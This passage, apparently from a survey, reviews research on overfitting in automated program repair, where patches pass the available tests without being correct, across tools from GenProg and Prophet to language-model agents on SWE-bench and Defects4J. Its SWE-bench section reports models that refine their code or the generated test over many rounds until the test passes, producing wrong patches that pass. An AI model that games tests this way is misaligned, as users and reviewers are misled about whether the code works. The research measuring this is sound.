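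In one php fault, the interpreter reported an error when a program only checked whether a position in a string existed. The correct patch puts a condition around the statement that reports the error. Another patch returns from the function before storing its result, and also passes because the failing test never checks that result. Prophet ranks this patch lower because it inserts a `return` ahead of an assignment in the same block, which greatly reduces a patch's score in the learned model.

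Since SPR and Prophet share a search space, comparing them shows the effect of the ranking alone. Long and Rinard also ran the same search in other orders:

| Order of testing | Defects with a correct patch found in 12 hours | Defects with a correct patch found first |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 7 |
| Likely fault location only | 15 | 8 |
| SPR's hand-written rules | 16 | 11 |
| Prophet without the features on variables and constants | 18 | 10 |
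| Prophet | 18 | 15 |

Without its features on variables and constants, Prophet still eventually found correct patches for at least as many defects, but for five more of them, a wrong patch came before the correct one. Plausible patches often differed mainly in which variable they used, and these features helped Prophet choose the right one.

Of the 69 defects, SPR found plausible patches for 38 and Prophet for 39. The first plausible patch overfitted for 27 of SPR's 38 defects (71%) and 24 of Prophet's 39 (62%). GenProg found plausible patches for 16 of the same defects but a correct patch for only one, an overfitting share of 94%. Although Prophet's overfitting share was lower than GenProg's, its wrong patches inflated its reported repair rate more, by 35 percentage points compared with 22.

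### Wider search and better judgement

One repair tool can be stronger than another by searching more widely, which puts correct patches for more faults within reach, or by better identifying which of its candidates are likely to be correct. In the model, a wider search changes c from zero to one for some faults but usually raises w as well, while better identification raises q.

In these experiments, enlarging the search space increased overfitting, while changing the ranking reduced it. On the 24 defects in the 2016 study, moving from the baseline space to the largest one raised the share of Prophet's first patches that were wrong from 7 of 22 to 11 of 17. Replacing SPR's rules with Prophet's ranking, in an unchanged space, lowered the share of first patches that were wrong.

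Ranking patches well matters most when the tests are weak. Long and Rinard calculated how many defects a developer would fix by reading up to ten of Prophet's plausible patches for each one. Outside php, the developer would fix 5 defects by reading the patches in Prophet's order, but only about 2 by reading them in random order. For php, the figures were 11 and 10.4, because the tests had already removed most of the wrong patches.

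Better ways of judging candidate patches can also make a larger search space usable. *The Remarkable Role of Similarity in Redundancy-based Program Repair* (2018) responds to Long and Rinard's result by using code similarity to rank the existing fragments that a tool might copy. Filters applied after the search serve the same purpose.

### Ratios outside these search spaces

The ratios of hundreds to one come from two closely related tools, one benchmark and a small number of defects. Other hand-built tools have produced far fewer wrong patches for each correct one. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 690 overfitting patches and 129 correct ones, or about five to one, that ten such tools generated for Java faults in Defects4J.

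A language model can write almost any patch, so there is no fixed list of candidates to count, and the model's probabilities determine which patches it is likely to produce. The formula still works for a single task if cq becomes the chance that one sample is correct and w the chance that it is wrong but plausible. But counts from a hand-built space are little help in estimating those chances. RepairLLaMA is a language model trained for repair that typically proposes up to 20 patches per bug. Williams and colleagues' data for it contain 107 overfitting patches and 63 correct ones, or 1.7 to one.

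When a tool produces one patch per task, correct patches can even be in the majority. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examined 229 tasks for which a patch written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed a set of machine-generated tests. Fifty of these patches, or 22%, failed the benchmark's own tests. With the older GPT-4o, 33% failed. The true shares of wrong patches are higher if some wrong patches also pass the benchmark's tests.

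The difference between wider search and better judgement still applies to language models, where drawing more samples widens the search. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that write short programs from scratch and try again until the tests pass. They checked the accepted programs with much larger test suites. The weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and for some of these models even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt.

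More attempts also raised the proportion of wrong programs among those accepted, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that passed on the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong. On any one task, the chance that an accepted program is wrong stays the same from one attempt to the next. Stroebl and colleagues found that if the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared, even if computing time were free.

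## Experiments with tests the repair tool never saw

Stroebl and colleagues identified which accepted programs were wrong by using a second, larger set of tests that was not used to accept them. Smith and colleagues had used the same idea in 2015 to study program repair without reading every patch by hand.

The repair tool is given one test suite, and its patches are then run on an independent second suite, the held-out tests. A patch overfits if it fails any held-out test. Researchers don't have to judge whether two pieces of code are equivalent, so they can check tens of thousands of patches. They can also change one condition at a time, such as the number of tests the tool is given, and measure the effect on the patches.

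### Student programs with two test suites

The IntroClass programs come from a C course of about 200 students. The assignments are small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions run from 13 to 24 lines. Each assignment has two test suites, each with 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment text alone. Smith and colleagues made the other with KLEE, a program analysis tool, which generated inputs that reach every branch of the instructor's solution.

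Smith and colleagues took the 778 faulty versions that passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. They gave the tools a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those tests and ran each combination with 20 random seeds, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. They then checked the patches against the generated suite. The tools included RSRepair, also called TrpAutoRepair, and AE. AE always returns the same patch for a program, so they ran it separately and left it out of the experiments that depended on random seeds.

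| Tool | Faulty programs patched | Held-out tests passed, median patch | Held-out tests passed, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 59.9% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 57.1% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 35.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

The last two columns give percentages of tests, not of patches. A median of 75% means that at least half of the patches failed a quarter or more of the held-out tests, so at least half of each tool's patches were overfitted. A patch that passes 75% of the tests may not have improved the program at all, because the faulty program may have passed as many before the repair.

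One student's median function returned nothing when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. In this case GenProg used the generated tests to find a patch, and the instructor's tests were used to evaluate it. The patch returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six generated tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number is the median, so the patch passes all six. On the instructor's tests, it returns 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), though the median is 6 in both cases. The student's faulty version passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passes five.

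With a different random seed, GenProg added a final `return n3` for any case not already handled. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues criticise it for keeping the student's checks for equal numbers, but those checks are sound because a value that occurs twice among three numbers is always their median. The program and tests were the same in both runs, so only the random seed determined whether GenProg produced a correct patch.

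### What made patches better or worse

Patches passed more held-out tests when the tool had seen a larger part of the instructor's suite. The trend was weak but statistically significant for both GenProg and TrpAutoRepair.

The source of the tests mattered more. When Smith and colleagues swapped the suites used for repair and evaluation, patches guided by KLEE's generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches guided by the instructor's tests did on KLEE's. The tests for the median function suggest why. The instructor's suite covers all six orderings of three different numbers, whereas KLEE accepted inputs such as (0, 0, 1) as long as they reached a new branch. However, the swap also changes which tests evaluate the patches, so part of the gap may arise because the instructor's tests are harder to pass.

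The more tests a program passed before repair, the more likely TrpAutoRepair was to make it worse on the held-out suite. GenProg showed a slight trend in the other direction, but it broke more than it fixed in programs that had passed fewer than 75% of the visible tests, and it barely improved the rest.

The students overfitted too. While working on an assignment, they could learn how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but not what the tests were, and many of their final versions failed generated tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools, although the students' results varied more. The students were beginners, so they are an undemanding standard for the tools, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two are equally good.

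Trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest set of edits that still passed the tests used for the repair did not reduce overfitting. Running several patches for the same fault and taking the most common output hardly helped either, because the patches tended to be wrong on the same inputs.

### Four tools on real Java faults

Results from 20-line programs may not carry over to real software. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (2020), Motwani, Soto and colleagues repeated the experiment on 357 faults from five Java projects in Defects4J. They rebuilt GenProg and TrpAutoRepair for Java and added two tools, Par and SimFix, that draw on developers' past fixes. Par applies 12 edit templates, choosing among them at random. SimFix looks for code in the same project that resembles the faulty code, adapts it with common edit patterns, and ranks the resulting patches.

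The projects' own tests guided the repair. Motwani and colleagues built the held-out suite by running a test generator, EvoSuite, on the developers' fixed version and recording that version's outputs as the expected ones. They kept a fault only if the suite executed every statement in the methods the developers had changed and at least 80% of the statements in the changed classes. Of the 106 faults that at least one tool had patched, 71 met this standard, nine of them only after the researchers wrote extra tests by hand. The median suite had 648 tests.

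| Tool | Faults patched, of 357 | Patches that passed all held-out tests | Overfitting share, by patches | Faults where the best patch improved the program | Faults where it made the program worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimFix | 68 (19.0%) | 46.1% | 53.9% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| GenProg | 49 (13.7%) | 24.3% | 75.7% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 44 (12.3%) | 19.5% | 80.5% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
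| Par | 38 (10.6%) | 13.8% | 86.2% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The more faults a tool patched, the lower its overfitting share. SimFix may look worse here than it should, because Motwani and colleagues counted every SimFix patch that made at least one failing test pass, a looser standard than plausibility. Four tools are too few to establish a rule, but the order fits what Long and Rinard found with SPR and Prophet. SimFix and Par both use developers' edit patterns, but SimFix, which ranks its candidates, came first, and Par, which picks at random, came last.

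The inflation hardly differs between the four tools. Multiplying each tool's overfitting share by the share of faults it patched would give an inflation of 10 percentage points for SimFix, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair and 9 for Par, if the overfitting shares also held when counting faults and held for all the patched faults. SimFix's reported rate would still be far more informative, because nearly half of it would be real fixes, compared with about a seventh for Par.

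The share of tests passed is an even less reliable measure of patch quality on large programs than on small ones. The unpatched Java programs already passed 98.3% of the held-out tests on average, and the patched ones passed about 96%, so even a patch that passes 96% of the tests may well have broken more than it fixed.

Motwani and colleagues found that larger visible suites gave better patches and suites with higher coverage gave worse ones, but both effects were tiny. Coverage measures which statements a suite executes, and a test can execute a statement without checking the behaviour that a wrong patch breaks. Tests written by developers usually led to better patches than generated tests, as in the student programs.

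### Why solving the constraints exactly does not help

Constraint-based tools construct code to satisfy the tests instead of guessing at edits, so one might expect them to overfit less than GenProg and its relatives. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) tested this with Angelix in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*.

1. It uses test runs to pick out a few expressions that are likely to be faulty.
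2. It replaces such an expression with an unknown, runs a test, and works out which values of the unknown would lead to the expected output.
3. A solver builds a new expression that takes those values, changing the original as little as possible.
4. Angelix runs the full suite. If a test fails, it adds that test to the constraints for its next attempt.

By default, Angelix starts with only two tests. Le and colleagues also replaced its solver with two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Enumerative, and ran its predecessor, SemFix. Besides IntroClass, they used 651 faults from Codeflaws, a collection of programs submitted to online programming contests. Each contest problem has one test suite that contestants can see and another that the organisers keep hidden.

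| Tool or solver | Overfitting share, IntroClass | Overfitting share, Codeflaws |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61/81 = 75% | 44/81 = 54% |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57/71 = 80% | 76/91 = 84% |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48/59 = 81% | 80/92 = 87% |
| SemFix | 86/99 = 87% | 38/56 = 68% |
| Average of the four | 81% | 73% |

Ye and colleagues summarise these results as an overfitting share of 73% to 81%, which matches the averages in the last row. Individual results range from 54% to 87%.

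In each of these cases, the solver satisfies all the constraints, but they cover only the tested inputs. Le and colleagues illustrate this with an expression that must equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both `y - x` and `x` satisfy the constraint. If the faulty expression was `x - y`, Angelix prefers `y - x` because it keeps the minus sign. This preference is a reasonable guess about what programmers get wrong, but nothing in the test supports it.

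The same thing happened with a student's median function. From the test (6, 2, 8), Angelix inferred that two `if` conditions both had to be false. Its patch met this requirement but failed on (8, 2, 6). When given (8, 2, 6) as a second test, Angelix inferred that one of the conditions had to be true for that input, and it found a correct patch.

On Codeflaws, 54% of the patches from Angelix's own solver overfitted, compared with 84% and 87% for the two replacement solvers, although all three worked from constraints derived in the same way. Le and colleagues suggest that the replacements did worse because they ignored the original expression. The choice among solutions that satisfy the constraints therefore matters as much here as ranking does in search-based repair. Angelix also overfitted less than the older SemFix on both benchmarks.

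Giving Angelix more tests had mixed results. On IntroClass, the share of its patches that overfit fell only from 84% to 75% when it used all of the instructor's tests instead of a quarter of them. Codeflaws has about three visible tests per program. Angelix produced more patches there when it used all of them for its constraints from the start, but the share that overfit rose from 54% to 81%. Le and colleagues think the Codeflaws test suites were so weak that almost any solution passed.

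*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is inherent in program repair whenever tests are only a partial oracle. Better search or solvers cannot rule it out, but the spread in the table suggests they can make it much less common.

### Language models refining patches against their own tests

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* applies the held-out design to language models, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models saw the problem report and the repository with its existing tests, but not the tests the developers wrote for their own fix. Agentless, a pipeline in which a model locates the fault and drafts patches, supplied one patch per task. A second system had the same model write a test from the problem report.

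This reverses the main IntroClass arrangement, since the repair tool uses machine-written tests and human-written tests check its patches. The generated tests are also less reliable than KLEE's, whose expected outputs came from a correct program.

If passing the generated test counted as success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a success rate of 51% (229 of 449 tasks). Only 40% of the tasks had a patch that also passed the developers' tests, so the rate would be inflated by 11 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate would be 39%, compared with 26% when patches also had to pass the developers' tests, an inflation of 13 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the stronger model, had both the smaller inflation and the lower overfitting share.

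The researchers then let the models refine their work on the tasks where the patch had failed the generated test. In each of up to 15 rounds, the model received the test, the code and the error logs, and changed either the test or the code. Claude got 22 of its 220 such tasks to pass, but 14 of those 22 patches failed the developers' tests. Across all tasks, refinement raised the overfitting share from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

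Of the eight apparent successes, one patch had already passed the developers' tests before refinement. Refinement also broke two other patches that had passed, so the net gain was five tasks.

One task concerned Django, a web framework, which displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The refined patch converts the value to JSON and, if the conversion fails, displays the placeholder for an empty field. It passes the generated test, which repeats the only example in the bug report. The developers' tests also include a value that cannot be converted, and they pass only if Django displays it unchanged. The refined patch would show users the empty-field placeholder instead of that value.

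At least 12 of Claude's 14 overfitting patches had already failed the developers' tests before refinement, so most of them were not good patches that refinement ruined. But they had also failed the generated test, and refinement removed that warning by making them pass it. Wu and colleagues note that a test no longer counts as unseen evidence once a model has used its result to revise a patch. They also caution that the experiment covers one refinement loop and does not show that all test-guided refinement lowers quality.

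When Claude could not see the test and learned only whether it passed, 13 of 18 refined patches still overfitted. When the other hints were withheld too, 8 of 14 did. The samples are too small to rank the settings, but the overfitting rate was high in all of them. Showing the models the developers' tests worked much better, but 13 of Claude's 223 passing patches (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) still broke behaviour that the repository's older tests checked.

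Both models date from early 2025 or before, and Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the percentages may not hold for current coding agents. The experimental design is easy to reuse, and SpecBench, a benchmark of test exploitation, uses the same split between visible and held-out tests.

### Wrong patches that pass both suites

A held-out suite is also finite and has gaps of its own. Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, measured how much such suites miss. For each IntroClass assignment, they wrote a formal specification, a condition that every output must meet. They then used Pex, a bug-finding tool, to search for inputs that made a patched program violate the specification, and confirmed each failure by running the program on that input.

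Zemín and colleagues found 2,120 distinct Angelix patches in the files that Le and colleagues had published. Of these, 422 passed every test in the two IntroClass suites combined. Pex found a failing input for 342 of the 422, or 81%. Many of the 422 patches repair the same programs. Of the 61 programs with a patch that passed both suites, only 16 had one for which Pex found no failing input, and the other 45 (74%) had no such patch. The 81% means that the overfitting shares Le and colleagues reported are too low, but it cannot be used to correct them because it is unclear which experiment each file came from.

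Much larger test suites can prevent most overfitting patches. Zemín and colleagues reran Angelix with both IntroClass suites as its visible tests, and 23 of its 89 patches were correct. With between 120 and 285 extra tests per assignment, 33 of its 36 patches were correct. With a thousand or more extra tests, the number of correct patches fell to 16, because Angelix ran out of time on 69 programs, compared with 5 originally. GenProg did not benefit, and its correct patches fell from 30 to 10 with the smaller set of extra tests.

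The gaps are harder to measure on real software because formal specifications are rare. Ye and colleagues generated over four million tests from developers' fixes to Defects4J faults and ran them on 381 patches that people had labelled as overfitting. The tests exposed 274 of them, or 72%. They also rejected 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Ten of those labels were wrong, and the other six rejections were false alarms, in some cases because the generated inputs were ones the program was never meant to handle. In this collection, the tests missed overfitting patches far more often than they rejected correct ones.

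Counting failures also doesn't measure how serious they are. A patch that reopens a security hole and one that misprints a rare error message might each fail one test out of 600.

The hardest requirement to meet is a second good test suite. Student exercises and contest problems have one because somebody has to grade them, but most real projects do not. Motwani and colleagues had to drop 35 of their 106 patched faults because they could not generate adequate tests. If wrong patches slip through more often in code that is hard to test, results from the remaining faults understate overfitting. SWE-bench has the same weakness because its held-out tests are ones that developers wrote for one particular fix. Other researchers have since added tests and rerun patches from its leaderboard.

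## Hand-checked patches from Java tools to language-model agents

Without a second good test suite, researchers usually have to read a plausible patch to know whether it is correct. They have done this for ten years on the same collection of Java faults, Defects4J. They judged at least 73% of the plausible patches to be wrong in a 2016 experiment, and between 13% and 33% for the systems they examined in 2026. Some of that decline may come from the benchmark and the graders. The overfitting share is still high for code with weaker tests.

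### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2016), Martinez, Durieux and colleagues ran Nopol and Java versions of GenProg and Kali, called jGenProg and jKali, on 224 Defects4J faults. Each run stopped at its first plausible patch or after three hours. The tools produced 84 patches for 47 of the faults.

One researcher compared each patch with the developers' fix, decided whether the two behaved the same way, and presented the verdict to a second researcher in a live session. If the two researchers disagreed or had doubts, they recorded the patch as unknown. Each patch took from a couple of minutes to several hours.

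Martinez and colleagues judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect. They left the other 12 undecided because they didn't know the programs well enough to judge them. The overfitting share was therefore 73% if all 12 were correct and 87% if all were wrong. Only 9 of the 47 faults received a patch they judged correct. They concluded that the problem Qi and colleagues had found in GenProg's patches was not limited to the C benchmark.

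Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) checked 64 plausible patches in *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*. Five repair systems produced the patches for 15 of the benchmark's 40 short programs, each of which is a classic algorithm with a fault on one line. The researchers ran each patch on EvoSuite tests and on random inputs suited to the program, using a correct version as the oracle. They also read every patch and called one incorrect only if they could give an input on which its output differed from the correct version's.

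Together, the three methods rejected 33 of the 64 patches, or 52%. When a patch passed all the generated tests, Ye and colleagues recorded the result as "unknown", not "correct", so 52% is a minimum for the share of wrong patches. Reading the patches as well makes it less likely that many wrong ones were missed.

### From genetic search to language models

The next Java tools varied widely in the share of their plausible patches that were correct. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (Durieux, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) collected the published results of 24 of them. ARJA, which uses genetic search as GenProg does, found plausible patches for 59 faults and correct ones for 18. SimFix found plausible patches for 56 and correct ones for 34. Elixir, which uses a learned model to rank its candidates, found plausible patches for 41 and correct ones for 26.

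Language models brought higher counts. GAMMA uses a small pretrained model to fill in repair templates, and RepairAgent is a coding agent. *From Guessing to Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both alongside those for its own system, TraceRepair. TraceRepair adds logging statements to the faulty method, runs the failing tests and records the values of important variables. Several agents then propose patches and criticise one another's failed attempts using those records.

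Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, tested four open models without an agent. They gave each model the faulty function and two worked examples, and sampled 200 patches per fault. Two of the researchers then read the plausible patches.

In the table, the first two rows count patches and the others count faults.

| Benchmark | System | Who labelled the patches | Correct / plausible | Overfitting share |
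|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J, 224 faults | jGenProg, jKali and Nopol | the tools' developers | 11/84, with 12 undecided | 73–87% |
| QuixBugs, 40 faults | five Java repair systems | developers of some of the tools, with generated tests | 31/64 not rejected | at least 52% |
| Defects4J, 224 faults | ARJA | its developers | 18/59 | 69% |
| Defects4J, 357 faults | SimFix | its developers | 34/56 | 39% |
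| Defects4J, 82 faults | Elixir | its developers | 26/41 | 37% |
| Defects4J, version 1.2 | GAMMA | its developers | 82/101 | 19% |
| Defects4J, 483 faults | LLaMA-2-13B | researchers testing four models | 37/93 | 60% |
| Defects4J, 483 faults | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | the same researchers | 94/133 | 29% |
| Defects4J, versions 1.2 and 2.0 | RepairAgent with GPT-3.5 | its developers | 164/186 | 12% |
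| Defects4J, 673 faults | TraceRepair with GPT-3.5 | its developers | 224/264 | 15% |
| Defects4J, 673 faults | TraceRepair with DeepSeek-V3.2 | its developers | 392/452 | 13% |

The rows differ in tool, labellers, faults and how much help each tool had in locating the fault. The 2016 tools had to find the faulty statement themselves, while TraceRepair received the exact faulty line and the four open models received the faulty function. A system given the fault's location has fewer opportunities to pass the tests by changing something else.

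Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Of the four models that Sun and colleagues tested, LLaMA-2-13B repaired the fewest faults and had the highest overfitting share. CodeLlama-7B came next, with an overfitting share of 40%, then StarCoder with 35%. DeepSeek-Coder-33B repaired the most faults and had the lowest share. Its inflation was 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for LLaMA-2-13B. Size alone does not explain the order, because CodeLlama-7B, which Meta had trained further on code, did better than LLaMA-2-13B, a general model nearly twice as large.

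Results from other systems are less consistent. Replacing GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 increased TraceRepair's plausible patches by 71% and slightly lowered its overfitting share. For ReinFix, which looks up repair ingredients while it works, the overfitting share rose with a stronger model, according to figures from Wu, Wu and colleagues. With GPT-3.5, 241 of its 299 plausible patches were correct, so 19% overfitted. With GPT-4o, it repaired more faults, 291, but 27% of its 397 plausible patches overfitted.

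### More repairs at almost the same overfitting share

In a November 2026 experiment, the share moved little even though the number of repairs rose. *BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a planning step to RepairAgent and ReinFix and ran both on all 835 faults in Defects4J 2.0. BRIEF gathers the faulty method's documentation comments, the failing tests and the surrounding code. A language model turns these into a repair plan, which states what the method should do, how the code violates that, and what needs to change. A second call to the same model checks the plan against the evidence. BRIEF allows up to three rounds of checking and gives the repair system only an accepted plan. If the checker accepts none, the repair system runs without a plan.

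One of the faults is in a library that reads command-line options. Some options belong to groups from which a user may select only one. According to a comment in the code, a method should check whether the user has already selected another option from the group, but it never does. RepairAgent had access to this comment and the failing test but ran out of attempts. With a plan that connected the comment to the test, it produced a correct patch.

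| System and model | Correct / plausible without BRIEF | Overfitting share | Correct / plausible with BRIEF | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66/77 | 14.3% | 204/238 | 14.3% |
| RepairAgent, GPT-6-Luna | 59/74 | 20.3% | 256/336 | 23.8% |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 192/288 | 33.3% | 309/385 | 19.7% |
| ReinFix, GPT-6-Luna | 203/293 | 30.7% | 327/407 | 19.7% |

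With BRIEF, RepairAgent correctly repaired three to four times as many faults, but its overfitting share stayed the same with one model and rose by 3.5 points with the other. The rise could be chance, since the lower figure comes from only 74 patches. The number of wrong patches therefore grew about as fast as the number of correct ones. With GPT-6-Luna, inflation rose from 1.8 to 9.6 percentage points.

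RepairAgent made unusually few correct repairs here without BRIEF. Its developers had reported 164 with GPT-3.5, a much older model, which is more than twice as many. Some of the several-fold gain with BRIEF may therefore come from overcoming a poor fit between RepairAgent and the newer models.

The additional repairs included harder faults. With BRIEF and GPT-6-Luna, RepairAgent's overfitting share was 20% for faults that the developers had fixed in one place and 36% for those they had fixed in several. If a system starts to solve harder faults, its overall overfitting share can stay the same even if the share falls for each kind of fault.

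ReinFix had more room for improvement because a third of its plausible patches were wrong. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 without BRIEF, it found plausible patches for 288 faults, 192 of them correct. With BRIEF, it produced 279 plausible patches for the same faults, 223 of them correct. The plans helped it produce more correct patches for faults it could already patch, as well as patch new ones.

Su and colleagues also tested RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna after removing parts of BRIEF. When they gave RepairAgent the raw evidence without a plan, it found 191 plausible patches, of which 34% overfitted. Turning the evidence into an unchecked plan raised the number to 287 and lowered the overfitting share to 25%, and checking the plan lowered the share to 24%. Leaving out the documentation raised the share from 24% to 34%, while leaving out the failing tests hardly changed the share but sharply reduced the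 number of repairs. These are single runs, but the effect of the documentation fits the explanation that patches overfit because the specification is incomplete, since documentation can describe behaviour that the tests don't check.

### Linux kernel crashes, where the only test is not crashing

Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, used language models to try to repair 143 memory errors in the Linux kernel. An automated tool had found each error by feeding the kernel unusual sequences of calls until it crashed. A patch passed if the program that caused the original crash could run for ten minutes on 26 virtual machines with the patched kernel without crashing any of them. By this standard, GPT-5 Thinking repaired 43% of the errors, and GPT-4o repaired 38% when it could retry after a failure.

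Shehada and colleagues then read 31 randomly chosen GPT-4o patches that had prevented the crash. They judged 14 (45%) wrong because these shared little with the developers' fixes beyond stopping the crash. Another 7, which they called "helpful", changed the right functions but did not properly address the cause, so they are still incorrect. The other 10 were plausibly correct, which puts the overfitting share at about 68%. The researchers report very similar proportions for CrashFixer, a more elaborate system that costs over a hundred times as much per fault.

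ReinFix with GPT-4o had an overfitting share of 27% on Defects4J. The repair systems and faults differ, so the tests may not explain the whole gap. Still, a kernel patch can pass by abandoning the operation that used to crash, much as GenProg could protect a web server by dropping every POST request.

A test may run without a crash even when the fault remains, because about a third of these faults do not crash the kernel on every run. In kGym, an earlier evaluation system that ran each test on a single virtual machine, the reported success rate of one method was 5.4%. Shehada and colleagues measured 1.4% for the same method with the stricter procedure.

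### Models that may remember the fixes

The Defects4J fixes have been public for years. If a model's training data included one, the model may reproduce it, and a labeller will rightly call the copy correct. This would lower the share of overfitting patches on Defects4J without making the model any better at repairing new faults.

*Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case of memorization. When given the first lines of a repaired Java function from the benchmark, codegen-multi, a 2022 model, completed the passage word for word, including the comments.

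Ramos and colleagues then measured how familiar several models were with the repaired files. In one test, a model was given the preceding code and had to predict the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. Codegen-multi succeeded 82% of the time on Defects4J, 34 percentage points more often than on new Java projects. Defects4J was the most familiar benchmark for every model family tested, but the gap was much smaller for newer models such as Llama 3.1. Ramos and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the newer models' far larger training data. Their tests cover whole files, so a model can also score high if it has memorized other code from the project but not the fix.

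Researchers who build repair systems have offered several reasons to think that memorisation matters little. *ThinkRepair* (2024) reports that only 24 of its 98 correct patches textually matched the developers' code. But a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently, and two people can independently write the same one-line change. *ASAD* (2026) argues that a model that retrieved memorised solutions would repair nearly every fault, whereas its best rate was 32.5%. That rate suggests the model had not memorised every fix, but it could still have memorised some.

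*CausalRepair* (2026) used a version of Defects4J in which the code looks different but behaves the same. Its system repaired 289 of these altered faults, compared with 97 for the underlying model alone. The changes make verbatim recall less useful, but a model might still adapt a memorised fix to the altered code.

Faults that appeared after a model was trained are a better test of whether it is recalling memorised fixes. Su and colleagues collected 41 Java faults from after DeepSeek-V3.2's release. With BRIEF, RepairAgent correctly repaired 20% of them, compared with 24% on Defects4J, and ReinFix repaired 39%, compared with 37%. If most of the Defects4J repairs had come from memorised fixes, both rates should have been much lower on the new faults.

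The share of plausible patches that overfitted was somewhat higher on the new faults. Four of RepairAgent's 12 plausible patches were wrong (33%, compared with 14% on Defects4J), as were 5 of ReinFix's 21 (24%, compared with 20%). With so few patches, changing one verdict would move RepairAgent's share by 8 points. The new faults also come from other projects, so even a real difference might not be due to memorization.

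Wu, Wu and colleagues gathered 21 faults dating from after September 2023. TraceRepair fixed 10 of them with GPT-3.5, a higher proportion than it managed on comparable Defects4J faults, but the faulty methods were only about half as long. The researchers report only the number of fixes, so readers cannot calculate an overfitting share.

### Tools that do best on the benchmark they grew up with

Developers can also fit a tool to a benchmark without training data, by debugging and adjusting it until it works well on that benchmark. Durieux and colleagues call this benchmark overfitting. They ran 11 Java tools on 2,141 faults from five benchmarks. At least one tool found a plausible patch for 47% of the faults in Defects4J, compared with 10% to 30% in each of the other four. All 11 tools did significantly better on Defects4J than on the other benchmarks combined.

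They suggest three possible causes:

- Developers may have removed technical problems that affected Defects4J but left those that affect other projects.
- The creators of Defects4J removed unrelated changes from each fix, which sometimes left useful code in the faulty version. In one case, the faulty program already contained a new method with part of the logic of the fix.
- Defects4J may contain more faults of the kinds that these tools can repair.

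Durieux and colleagues favour the first explanation. Attempts ended in an error 21% of the time on Defects4J, but 53% and 65% of the time on two other collections of real faults. Errors can't be the whole explanation, because the tools patched only 21% of a set of student programs even though almost no attempts on them ended in an error.

The experiment counted plausible patches without checking which were correct, so it shows that reported rates are higher on Defects4J than elsewhere, but not that the overfitting share is lower. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence on that share from running their four models on 106 faults in C and C++ projects, with the same labellers and rules as for Defects4J. DeepSeek-Coder's overfitting share rose from 29% to 78%, and only 15 of the four models' 87 plausible patches were correct. Familiarity is only one possible cause, because the programming language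 also changed and some of the functions were much longer. But a share measured on Defects4J is clearly a poor guide to the share on other projects.

### Developers who grade their own tools

Developers graded their own tools in most rows of the first table. Martinez and colleagues acknowledged that they had built all three tools they tested. For TraceRepair, two of the developers labelled each patch independently and counted it as not correct if they still disagreed after discussion. This guards against one person's mistakes but not a bias that both share.

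Some evidence suggests that such bias is modest. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) cites a comparison by Le and colleagues (2019), who had independent developers label 118 patches. The developers' labels differed from the original ones for 13 patches, but seven of those were originally labeled "unknown".

In Ye and colleagues' Defects4J collection, 10 of the 257 patches labelled correct were wrong. If RepairAgent's patches were mislabelled at the same rate, its overfitting share with BRIEF and DeepSeek-V3.2 would rise from 14% to about 18%. Errors of this size could reverse the order of two systems with similar results, but they could not account for the drop in overfitting from 73% or more in 2016.

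### Deciding a comparison when labels are missing

Many patches pass the tests but have no label because nobody has read them. Researchers often count these patches as incorrect, and that convention can decide the winner of a close comparison. Nafis instead treats a comparison as decided only if no possible set of missing labels would change the winner.

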